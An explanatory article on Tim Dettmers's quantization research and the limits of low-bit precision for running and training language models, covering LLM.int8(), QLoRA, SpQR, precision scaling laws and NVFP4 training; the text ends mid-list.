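# Tim Dettmers on low-bit precision and its limits

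## What numerical precision is and why fewer bits help

Tim Dettmers is an assistant professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. He created and maintains bitsandbytes, a software library for working with models in 8 and 4 bits, which was growing by 2.2 million installations a month according to his Schmidt Sciences fellowship profile. *QLoRA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 70 billion weights (train it a little further on new data) from 840 GB to 46 GB.

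Dettmers's main subject is numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number in a model. His statements about how far precision can fall seem at first to conflict. In November 2024 he said that there was little left to gain from lowering it, and in December 2025 that GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, would no longer improve meaningfully. But in September 2026 he announced in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that his lab's software could run a model at 1.5 bits per weight, fast and with high-quality output.

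### Rounding to fewer bits

A language model is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications. The numbers it learns in training are its weights, and the numbers it computes from a particular input are its activations. Developers commonly store both in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Floating point works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, and the rest for the digits. FP8 and FP4 work the same way with 8 and 4 bits. Sixteen bits give 65,536 patterns, eight give 256, and four give 16. In the FP4 format that Nvidia's chips use, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

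Quantization means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of values. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common method. The computer divides every number in a group by the group's largest absolute value, multiplies by the highest available level (127 for 8-bit integers) and rounds to the nearest integer. It also stores the scale so that it can later turn the integers back into approximations of the original numbers.

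With 4-bit integers, the levels can run from −7 to 7. For example, the numbers 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 and 6.0 have a maximum of 6.0, so neighbouring levels are 6.0 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.857 apart. The table shows the values recovered from the 4-bit integers, first with one scale for all four numbers and then with two blocks of two, each with its own scale.

| Original | Level, one scale | Recovered | Level, two blocks | Recovered |
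|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.214 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.857 | −7 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.857 |
| 6.0 | 7 | 6.0 | 7 | 6.0 |

Under a single scale, 0.2 rounds to zero and −0.5 becomes 71% too large in magnitude. The 0.9 stays close to its original value only because it happens to lie near a level; a 0.4 would have become zero. The 6.0 is stored at the top level and the three small numbers round to −1, 0 and 1, so eleven of the fifteen levels are unused.

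Splitting the numbers into two blocks fixes the problem for half of them. The largest value in the first block is 0.5, so its levels are only 0.071 apart, and both of its numbers come back almost unchanged. The block containing 6.0 is no more accurate than before. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) explain that blocks are used because they limit the error an outlier causes to the values in its own block.

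Large language models develop outlier features, which are activation dimensions with much larger values than the rest. They increase rounding errors for the other values that share a scale with them.

### What the scales cost

Block scales also take up memory. In the example, a 16-bit scale for every two numbers would add 8 bits to each number, twice what the number itself occupies, so practical blocks are longer. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 bits to each weight, so a nominally 4-bit model takes 4.25 bits per weight.

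NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips process directly, has shorter blocks and smaller scales. Each block of 16 values shares one 8-bit scale, which makes (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per value, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*. Each matrix also has a 32-bit scale, but spread over millions of values it adds almost nothing. MXFP8, the corresponding 8-bit format, has 32 values per block, which makes (32 × 8 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 bits per value, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*.

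Bits per weight is therefore an average, and it need not be a whole number even without scales. A weight that can only be −1, 0 or +1 carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information if the three values are equally common. Software can pack five such weights into one 8-bit byte, because their 3⁵ = 243 combinations fit within the byte's 256 patterns. Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, got below 1.585 bits by using the fact that the three values are often not equally common. The method uses one bit for every weight to mark whether it is zero, and adds a sign bit only for nonzero weights. If a fraction z of the weights is zero, this takes 2 − z bits per weight. In the sparsest of the 29 models Dubey measured, 51.5% of the weights were zero, which gives 1.485 bits per weight.

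### Memory-limited and arithmetic-limited work

The plainest gain from fewer bits is size. A model's weights occupy their number times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits into bytes. For 70 billion weights:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Ceiling on tokens per second for one user, at one H100's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 24 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 48 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 96 |
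| 1.5 | 13 GB | 255 |

The last column shows the other gain, speed. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. (Models that activate only some of their weights for each token read less.) The number of tokens per second therefore cannot exceed the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, divided by the size of the weights in bytes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses this rule to get the limits of 24 and 96 tokens per second for Nvidia's H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes per second. The limits in the other two rows come from the same calculation. The 16-bit model does not fit on one H100, so its users would need several chips and would get their combined bandwidth.

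That rule does not include arithmetic speed. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer point out that on a GPU, fetching a number from memory usually takes over 100 times as long as doing a single operation on it. So a chip can load a weight in 4 bits, expand it to 16, multiply in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and still finish sooner than if it had loaded the weight in 16 bits.

That holds only while few tokens share each loaded weight. When a server answers many users at once, it reads a weight once and applies it to a token from each of them, and with enough tokens the multiplications take longer than the reading. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows how to calculate where this happens. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and each token requires one multiplication and one addition with it, so the chip does one operation per byte for each token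 in the batch (the group it processes together). An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 295 operations per byte. Memory speed is therefore the limit until the batch reaches about 300 tokens, after which arithmetic speed is.

Smaller weights lower the crossover. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the chip reads half as many bytes for the same operations, so the crossover falls by half, from 240 tokens to 120 on Google's TPU v5e. Similarly, 4-bit weights lower it to about 75 on an H100. Past the crossover, shrinking the stored weights further saves memory but no time. Only a chip that multiplies faster in lower precision, as Blackwell does in 8 and 4 bits, can then speed up the work, and both the weights and the activations must be in low precision.

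Training and reading a long prompt are both limited by arithmetic speed, because both run thousands of tokens through the model together.

Published timings fit this account fairly well. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) collected them for models of 9 to 20 billion weights in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*. For Google's Gemma 3 12B on an H100, 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic cut the time for a single request from 3.73 to 2.73 seconds, a speedup of 1.37. At 256 simultaneous requests, the time fell only from 14.07 to 13.81 seconds. The 16-bit crossover is just above 256 requests according to the H100's specifications, but H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised arithmetic speed, which lowers the real crossover to about 240. The large-batch result comes from one model in one source, and Kadvani and colleagues rate their confidence in it as low.

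The single-request speedup also falls short of the nearly fourfold gain that reading a quarter of the bytes should allow. Some of the shortfall comes from work that does not shrink with the weights, such as expanding them back to 16 bits. Much of it can come from the software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares two programs for 4-bit weights, running a model of 7 billion weights on the same small GPU, an Nvidia L4. One was 1.38 times as fast as 16-bit and the other 3.59 times, close to the 3.76 that its 4.25 bits per weight would allow.

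Memory also remains a constraint with many users, because each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip rereads for each new token. Quantizing only the weights does not shrink this cache. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) points out that batching spreads the work of loading weights over many requests but does not help with the caches. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, which is more than the weights take up at 4 bits.

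### Rounding after training and during it

Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished model. It is quick and often works. NVIDIA converted the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 from FP8 to NVFP4 this way and reported a loss of 1% or less on key language tasks, although NVIDIA was testing its own format.

Quantization-aware training applies rounding during training so that the model learns weights that work well despite it. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes how the weights should change. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the computer keeps a master copy of the weights in full precision and uses a rounded copy in the forward pass.

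The master copy lets small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded weight. In the first block of the earlier example, suppose that training lowers the weight 0.2 by 0.001 at each step while the block's scale stays fixed. The rounded copy is 0.214, and the next level down is 0.143. The rounded copy stays at 0.214 for 21 steps, then drops to 0.143 at the 22nd, when the master value falls below the midpoint between the two levels. If the computer had stored only the rounded weight, each small change would have been rounded away and the weight would never have moved.

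Rounding also causes a problem in the backward pass. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes its rounded value, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere and gives no information about how to adjust the weight. The most common fix, the straight-through estimator, computes the backward pass as if there were no rounding.

None of this reduces the compute needed for training. Quantization-aware training only simulates the rounding and keeps high-precision arithmetic underneath, and *QaRL* (2026) distinguishes it from training that actually runs in a low-bit format. Low-bit training rounds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which the backward pass produces. According to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), low-bit training speeds up both the forward and backward passes, while quantization-aware training is meant to recover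 the accuracy of a model that will later run in few bits. Models trained in low precision and models converted to it afterward are both widely used. *A Dive into LLM Quantization* lists DeepSeek-V3 as trained natively in FP8, and Kimi-K2, another large Chinese model, as converted to FP8 after training.

### Three separate questions

Near the end of Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*, Dettmers makes three claims within about three minutes: the next generation of GPUs will more or less be the last, 4 bits are "pretty good" for inference (running a finished model), and 4 bits are "quite questionable" for training. These claims address different questions, so evidence about one may not settle the others.

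One question is how few bits can store a trained model. The answer depends on the number of weights as well as accuracy at a given number of bits per weight, because a model with 60 billion weights at 4 bits each takes the same space as one with 30 billion at 8 bits, and the larger model may be better. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer therefore study bit-level scaling, which is how accuracy changes with the total number of bits in a model.

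Another question is how few bits are enough to train a model. During training, the gradients must also stay accurate enough after rounding, and errors can accumulate over many steps. A model that works well when stored in 4 bits may therefore have needed 16 bits during training.

It remains unclear whether hardware will keep getting cheaper per operation. Lower-precision arithmetic has been one source of that gain, and a floor on training precision would end further gains from it in training. Chips could still improve at the same precision, and even if they stopped improving, people could still fit a finished model into less memory.

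## Dettmers's experiments on trained models, from 8 bits to 4

Between August 2022 and June 2023, Dettmers and his co-authors published four papers on storing trained models in fewer bits. They started at 8 bits, with the largest open models of the time, and ended between 3 and 5 bits. Because all four papers used models that were already trained, they provide very little evidence about how few bits are enough to train one.

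### Why large models broke 8-bit arithmetic

Earlier work on 8-bit language models had covered models of up to about 350 million weights. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues tried the usual methods on models of up to 13 billion weights. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better. A perplexity of 12 is like choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

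| Weights | 32-bit | 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 8-bit, one scale per row and column | 8-bit with outliers in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

With one scale per matrix, the model with 13 billion weights did worse than the one with 1.3 billion because of outlier features. Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. Other dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. The smallest models have one or two outlier features, which appear in only some of the layers. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, they appear in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. In that model, a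 text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions.

The paper describes a sudden jump in the share of affected layers, from 65% to 100%, between models with 6 and 6.7 billion weights. However, the 6-billion model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the 6.7-billion one is from Meta, so some of the jump may reflect differences in training. The change looks smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that outliers depend more on how well a model predicts text than on how many weights it has.

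A blog post from the same month, *llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022), gives an example of the damage. One row of activations contains nine values between −2.11 and 0.34, and an outlier of −67. Quantizing the row to 8 bits turns −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 into zero, and −0.28, −0.29 and −0.38 into −0.53. Without the outlier, quantization would barely change the values.

Giving each token its own scale does not help, because an outlier feature is large for most tokens and so reduces precision in most rows. Removing the outliers does not help either. When the researchers set those few dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed the same number of random dimensions.

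Their solution uses the fact that a matrix product is a sum over dimensions, which a program can split into two parts:

XW = Σ (outlier dimensions) xₕwₕ + Σ (all other dimensions) xₕwₕ

Here xₕ is the column of activations for dimension h, and wₕ is the row of weights that multiplies it. The program computes the first sum in 16 bits and the second in 8, then adds the results. Any dimension with a value above 6 goes into the first sum. Models of up to 13 billion weights never had more than seven such dimensions, so over 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits. This removed almost all of the loss, as the last column of the table shows. On accuracy tests, the method did as well as 16 bits for models of up to 175 billion weights.

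The method saved memory but did not increase speed. The open model BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, ran on three 80 GB A100 GPUs instead of eight, but took 247 milliseconds per token for a single user, compared with 239 in 16 bits. For small models, the extra steps made matrix multiplications several times slower than in 16 bits.

The paper's appendix has a few training experiments, which went less well. In a model with 1.1 billion weights, training the feed-forward layers in 8 bits did not hurt perplexity (9.93, against 9.99 in 32 bits). Doing the same for the linear layers of the attention mechanism raised perplexity to 10.52, and moving 1% of the dimensions to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.41. Even so, Dettmers wrote in the blog post that models could probably be trained in less than 8 bits without loss if the outliers were handled separately.

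### What to do with a fixed number of bits

LLM.int8() was meant to avoid any loss of performance. Four months later, in *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer accepted some loss and asked how best to use a fixed amount of memory, for example for 60 billion weights at 4 bits or 30 billion at 8.

They ran more than 35,000 experiments on five families of open models ranging from 19 million to 176 billion weights. They rounded the weights to between 3 and 8 bits, kept 16-bit versions for comparison, and left the activations in 16 bits. For each precision, they plotted average accuracy on four language tests against the model's total number of bits.

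The curves were almost parallel, so the best precision hardly depended on model size. For a given total number of bits, accuracy rose steadily as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, then dropped at 3. This is partly because going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the number of weights that fit, but going from 4 to 3 adds only a third more, while each bit removed roughly doubles the gaps between levels.

At 3 bits, the largest OPT and Pythia models fell to about 35% accuracy, which is close to guessing, while GPT-2 and BLOOM remained stable. For the largest BLOOM model, 3 bits were slightly better than 4, though not significantly. This was the only exception to the 4-bit rule in the main results. There are also practical exceptions, because models come in only a few sizes. A 48 GB GPU cannot hold a model of 175 billion weights at 4 bits, so its owner does better with 66 billion weights at 5 bits.

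Dettmers and Zettlemoyer then looked for ways to improve on these curves and found only two that worked. The first was to use smaller blocks. Cutting the block size from 1,024 weights to 64 adds 0.24 bits per weight, but it improved the accuracy of 4-bit Pythia models almost as much as a whole extra bit. The second was to choose better levels. Floating-point levels usually beat evenly spaced integers, and quantile quantization, which places the levels so that each is used equally often, gave the best results. But it requires the chip to look up each value in a table, which is hard to do quickly on a GPU. Neither change made a difference at 6 to 8 bits, because rounding did little harm there.

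Separating the outliers had made 8-bit arithmetic work, but it did not help at 4 bits. These experiments kept the activations in 16 bits, so outliers could no longer distort their scales. Keeping the weights for the top 2% of outlier dimensions in 16 bits made 3-bit OPT and Pythia models stable again, but they were still worse than 4-bit models of the same total size.

The paper therefore gave reasons to expect progress to stop at 4 bits, and it described the trade-off as hard to improve. But it also called work below 4 bits promising because of *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), a method that the main experiments had left out. GPTQ runs a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to measure which rounding errors matter. It rounds the weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel the error. Suppose two weights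 of 0.4 always receive the same input and must become whole numbers. Rounding each to the nearest gives 0 and 0, a total of 0 instead of 0.8. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1, so the total is off by only 0.2.

The benefit at low precision was very large. At 3 bits with one scale per row, ordinary rounding raised the perplexity of OPT's largest model, with 175 billion weights, from 8.34 to about 7,300. With GPTQ it was 8.68. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared 2-bit GPTQ with their own 3-bit floating-point method and found GPTQ ahead at every block size they listed:

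| Block size | Perplexity, 2-bit GPTQ | Perplexity, 3-bit float |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11.84 | 13.26 |
| 256 | 10.00 | 10.38 |
| 64 | 9.18 | 9.99 |

This shows that calibration data can be worth more than a bit per weight, but not that 2 bits are better than 4 for a given amount of memory. The 9.18 matches the result of Frantar and colleagues for the largest OPT model, which takes up about 50 GB at 2 bits. The next largest, with 66 billion weights, has a perplexity of 9.34 even in 16 bits, so the 2-bit model was the best OPT model that would fit into 50 GB. A fairer comparison would have been with a 4-bit model of about 100 billion weights, but OPT does not include one of that size. Frantar and colleagues also found that many units in the early layers of the 66-billion model were dead, so it may have been a weak baseline.

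GPTQ still needed small blocks. Without them, it did worse at 3 bits than the floating-point method with blocks of 64. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer did not run their full set of experiments with GPTQ because it would have taken too much compute, which they estimated at 5,120 GPU-days for the two largest models alone. Their finding that 4 bits are best therefore applies mainly to methods that use no calibration data.

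It is also a guide to speed only for small batches. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer put the limit at batches of about 60 on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, and 200 on its successor, the RTX 4090. They wrote that a service with thousands of requests per second would require new scaling laws that also cover low-bit activations. Dettmers later cited the paper as proof that hardware number formats are already optimal, although its experiments used 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

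### Fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model

Storing a model in 4 bits reduces the memory needed to run it, but ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and needs far more memory. Fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights this way takes over 780 GB, or 12 bytes per weight. That is enough for a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient and the two 32-bit running averages that a common optimizer (the program that updates the weights) keeps for each weight. In *QLoRA*, published in May 2023, Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to under 48 GB, so one professional GPU was enough.

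Most of the saving comes from not training the original weights. QLoRA stores them in 4 bits, freezes them, and trains small additional matrices called low-rank adapters. A layer that normally computes XW now computes XW + sXL₁L₂, where s is a fixed number and L₁ and L₂ are the adapters. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, for example, L₁ could be 8,192 by 64 and L₂ 64 by 8,192. Together they would have about 1 million numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Only the adapters need gradients and running averages. Because the 4-bit weights never change, there are no small updates to them that rounding could erase.

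QLoRA also has three techniques for saving memory:

- **NormalFloat (NF4)** is a 4-bit format based on quantile quantization. The weights of trained models roughly follow a bell curve, so the researchers could fix the 16 levels in advance, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. They call the format optimal because it uses all levels about equally, which is not the same as making the rounding error as small as possible. The better evidence is a comparison on models of up to 13 billion weights. Average perplexity was 34.34 with 4-bit integers, 31.07 with the FP4 format that Nvidia later built into its chips, and 27.41 with NF4.
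- **Double quantization** rounds the block scales as well. With blocks of 64 weights, 32-bit scales cost 0.5 bits per weight. Storing them in 8 bits, with a second 32-bit scale for every 256 of them, costs 8 ÷ 64 + 32 ÷ (64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits. This saves about 3 GB on a model of 65 billion weights.
- **Paged optimizers** move the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory when the GPU is about to run out, and bring it back when needed. The paper has few measurements of these, but reports no slowdown for 65 billion weights at a batch size of 16.

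QLoRA stores the base model's weights in 4 bits but does its arithmetic in 16. Each time the GPU uses a block of weights, it expands them to BF16 before multiplying, in both the forward and the backward pass. The adapters are also in 16 bits. So QLoRA shows that a model stored in 4 bits is accurate enough to fine-tune, but it is not an example of training in 4 bits.

The 4-bit storage itself did little or no harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of 7 to 65 billion weights averaged 53.1% with adapters on NF4 weights and 53.0% with the same kind of adapters on 16-bit weights. Dettmers and colleagues also matched full 16-bit fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion weights, but lacked the resources to make that comparison at 33 or 65 billion. At 11 billion, though, full fine-tuning scored 62.0 on a set of instruction tasks, 16-bit adapters 60.7 and QLoRA 60.9, so the adapters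 seem to have lowered the score by about a point and the 4-bit weights not at all. Researchers still use the method, and *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) reports fine-tuning 4-bit models without loss.

QLoRA became known partly for Guanaco, a family of chatbots that the researchers trained with it. The largest, with 65 billion weights, took 24 hours to train on one GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 95% confidence interval was 4.4 points either way. GPT-4 also tended to favour whichever answer came first, giving Guanaco 101.9% when its answer was first and 96.7% when ChatGPT's was. GPT-4's choices agreed only weakly with those of human judges, who ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight systems on these prompts, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Dettmers and colleagues warned that chatbot benchmarks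 of the time were not trustworthy. The scores also provide little evidence about precision, because there was no 16-bit Guanaco to compare with.

### Between 3 and 4 bits

A month after QLoRA, *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) followed up the suggestion that calibration data could take models below 4 bits. The method combines GPTQ with very small blocks, rounded block scales and separate storage for outliers. These outliers are individual weights, whereas LLM.int8() handled whole dimensions of the activations. SpQR treats a weight as an outlier if rounding it would change a layer's output a lot even after the other weights have been adjusted to compensate. In some cases, 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the error.

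SpQR keeps these weights in 16 bits and also stores their positions, so each one takes about 32 bits. It can therefore store only a small share of the weights this way. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary weights take 3 bits, the block scales and offsets add 0.5, and the 0.4% of weights that count as outliers add 0.004 × 32 ≈ 0.13, for a total of about 3.63 bits per weight.

The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, had these perplexities:

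| Method | Bits per weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 16 | 3.53 |
| SpQR | 4.71 | 3.57 |
| SpQR | 3.90 | 3.68 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 3.83 |
| Ordinary rounding | 4 | 3.87 |

At 4.71 bits the loss is about 1%, which Dettmers and colleagues call near-lossless. The comparison with GPTQ slightly favors SpQR, because GPTQ has no room for small blocks at exactly 4 bits. Much of SpQR's lead seems to come from the blocks, since it still reached 3.74 at 3.63 bits without storing any outliers separately. At about 3.5 bits, SpQR's average accuracy on five tests was between 0.2 and 1 percentage point below 16-bit for the four LLaMA sizes.

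Models compressed with SpQR generated text only 20 to 30% faster than 16-bit models, although their weights took up less than a third of the memory. The scattered outliers need a separate multiplication, which the researchers had not managed to merge with the main one.

The paper gives 3.36 bits as the best balance of quality and size, and Dettmers reported a "performance cliff" at 3.35 bits. Its results for different block sizes on the largest LLaMA look more like a steepening slope. Going from 4.0 bits to 3.41 raised the best perplexity by 0.08, from 3.67 to 3.74 after rounding. Removing another 0.34 bits raised it by 0.25, to 3.99. These figures are for one post-training method on one model, and they measure how well it predicts existing text. Dettmers and colleagues had only a handful of samples to show how well the compressed models wrote, and they listed this as the main limitation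 of their work.

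## The 2024 claim that quantization is reaching its limits, tested against training runs

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer did not account for the amount of training data when they found that 4-bit precision was optimal for stored models. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues added this variable in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, which appeared in November 2024 and later at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They fitted formulas to 465 training runs, using models with 30 to 220 million weights and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of data, then checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. The paper has one formula for rounding a finished model and another for training in low precision, and much of the argument that followed depends on which one applies.

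### The two formulas

For a model trained in 16 bits and rounded afterward, the formula with its fitted exponents is:

added loss = C × D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34 × e^(−P ÷ 0.59)

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant. Training on ten times as much data multiplies the added loss by 10^0.51 ≈ 3.2. Each bit removed per weight multiplies it by about 5.4.

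If rounding a model to 4 bits adds 0.010 to its loss after 1 trillion training tokens, it would add 0.032 after 10 trillion. Using about 0.7 more bits per weight would bring the added loss back to 0.010. A whole extra bit would make up for 28 times as much data.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error does more harm. In their smallest models, extra training eventually made the rounded model worse. The damage also grew with training when they used GPTQ and two other rounding methods. At 8 bits, however, more training would hurt only with what they call a truly unreasonable amount of data. The effect starts to matter at around 5 bits, in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight.

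The second formula covers models that use low precision during training:

loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

N_eff is the effective number of weights. The three brackets account for the precision of the weights, the activations and the attention cache, and each reduces N_eff as its precision falls. A model trained in few bits therefore performs like a smaller model trained in many bits.

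Kumar and colleagues assume that compute rises in proportion to the number of bits, so the same compute can train twice as many weights in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The best precision is then the one that gives the largest number of effective weights for a given amount of compute. The second and third columns below follow from the constants in the paper's appendix, which include an offset in each exponent that the formula above omits. The last two columns show Kumar and colleagues' test of floating-point formats, in which every model used the same amount of compute.

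| Bits | Effective share of the weights | Effective weights at equal cost (16-bit = 1) | Size of test model | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 0.50 | 220 million | 3.198 |
| 16 | 99% | 1.00 | 440 million | 3.057 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.67 | 880 million | 3.009 |
| 7 | 74% | 1.70 | not tested | not tested |
| 6 | 61% | 1.64 | 1.17 billion | 2.997 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.77 | 1.76 billion | 3.233 |

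The optimum is 7 to 8 bits, regardless of the budget. A 4-bit model would need about five times as many weights to make up for the lost precision.

Kumar and colleagues called their trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive" and said the fitted constants were unlikely to be useful elsewhere. They measured only loss, used one architecture, and simulated low precision on ordinary hardware. They also rounded only the forward pass, whereas real low-bit training rounds the backward pass too.

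Kumar and colleagues also probably made 4 bits look worse than necessary by giving each activation matrix a single scale, the arrangement that had failed for large models in LLM.int8(). At 4 bits, the bracket for activations is 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the weights and 0.83 for the cache, so activations account for most of the loss. The researchers acknowledged that using a single scale might explain some of this sensitivity, although activations remained harder to round than weights when both had the same kind of scale.

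### Dettmers's reading of the paper

Dettmers had commented on the paper before publication, and Kumar thanks him in the acknowledgements. On 12 November 2024, Dettmers wrote in a thread on X that the paper was strong evidence that quantization was reaching its limits. He argued that the more tokens a model trains on, the more precision it needs. He wrote that most progress in AI had come from faster computing, which had relied on going from 32 bits to 16 and then 8, and that this was coming to an end. He called 4-bit training "a lie" and argued that if quantization failed, other ways of making models more efficient, such as removing weights, would fail too.

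He saw three ways forward. Companies could build larger data centers, which he expected to work for about two more years. They could route each request to a model of suitable size or specialty. Or they could use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

The paper fitted a view he already held. In January 2026 he wrote that he had left quantization research in August 2024, three months before the thread, because returns were diminishing. He had also worked on low-precision training himself, co-writing the 2023 paper on SwitchBack, a method for training in 8-bit integers. On a vision-language model with about a billion weights, SwitchBack matched the accuracy of 16-bit training to within 0.1 percentage points and was 13 to 25% faster. It did the forward pass and half of the backward pass in 8 bits, but switched back to 16 bits to compute the gradients of the weights.

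His first step, that more data needs more precision, is right for models rounded after training but only partly right for models trained in low precision. The second formula has precision in one term and data in another, so the penalty for training in 4 bits stays the same however long the run is. More data needs more precision only if the developer has fixed the number of weights in advance. Additional tokens then improve the model less and less, and at some point the computing is better used for extra bits.

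That case also covers his statement that many models need more than 8 bits. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, and the formula gives an optimum of 13 or 14 bits for such a model. With the same data, the optimum is between 10 and 11 bits for 70 billion weights and about 8 for 405 billion. (Dettmers's thread has an example with 20 billion tokens, but the chart he was discussing measures data in trillions.) So the statement follows from the paper, but only by extrapolation to models more than 36 times the size of those used to fit the formula.

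"Need" is too strong a word, partly because the optimum is also very shallow. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in 8 bits with the same amount of computing would raise its predicted loss by only about 0.1%. Developers usually fix a model's size to limit the cost of running it, but Kumar and colleagues note in a footnote that a model with twice as many weights in 8 bits costs the same to run as the original in 16, and reaches a lower loss.

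The test runs support Dettmers's point about shrinking gains. At equal compute, going from 32 to 16 bits lowered the loss by 0.141, from 16 to 8 by 0.048, and from 8 to 6 by 0.012, but at 4 bits the loss rose sharply. The paper does not support his broader claim that efficiency cannot be cheated, which he based on his own failed research, because it has no experiments on removing weights or on other ways to improve efficiency.

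### Later training runs in 4 bits

Under the formula, a 4-bit method would beat 8 bits if it kept over 41% of the weights effective, instead of 19%. Two studies soon reported lower optimal precisions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training*, from January 2025, put the most compute-efficient precision between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of compute budgets. It also partly supported Dettmers. In its formula, the harm from low-precision training grows with the amount of data, and past a critical amount, further training makes the model worse.

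A month later, *QuEST* (2025) reported stable training with weights and activations as small as 1 bit, with the best results at around 4 bits. Its models were small, and it rounded only the forward pass, as Kumar and colleagues had. The result is therefore better evidence about which models are worth storing and running than about the cost of training them.

Nvidia then tested 4-bit training at a realistic scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, over 800 tokens per weight, and compares it with the same model trained in FP8. Most linear layers used 4 bits for all three matrix multiplications: the one in the forward pass, and the two in the backward pass that compute gradients for the activations and for the weights.

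The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit (FP8) model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when the researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of each update). On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. In coding, the 4-bit model scored 56.67% and the 8-bit model 59.52%, a difference the researchers thought might be noise.

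They needed several techniques to get there, and removing any one of them made the loss worse:

- **Higher precision for some layers.** They kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. Attention and the embeddings stayed in 16 or 32 bits, and the master copy of the weights in 32. When they put every linear layer in 4 bits, training broke down.
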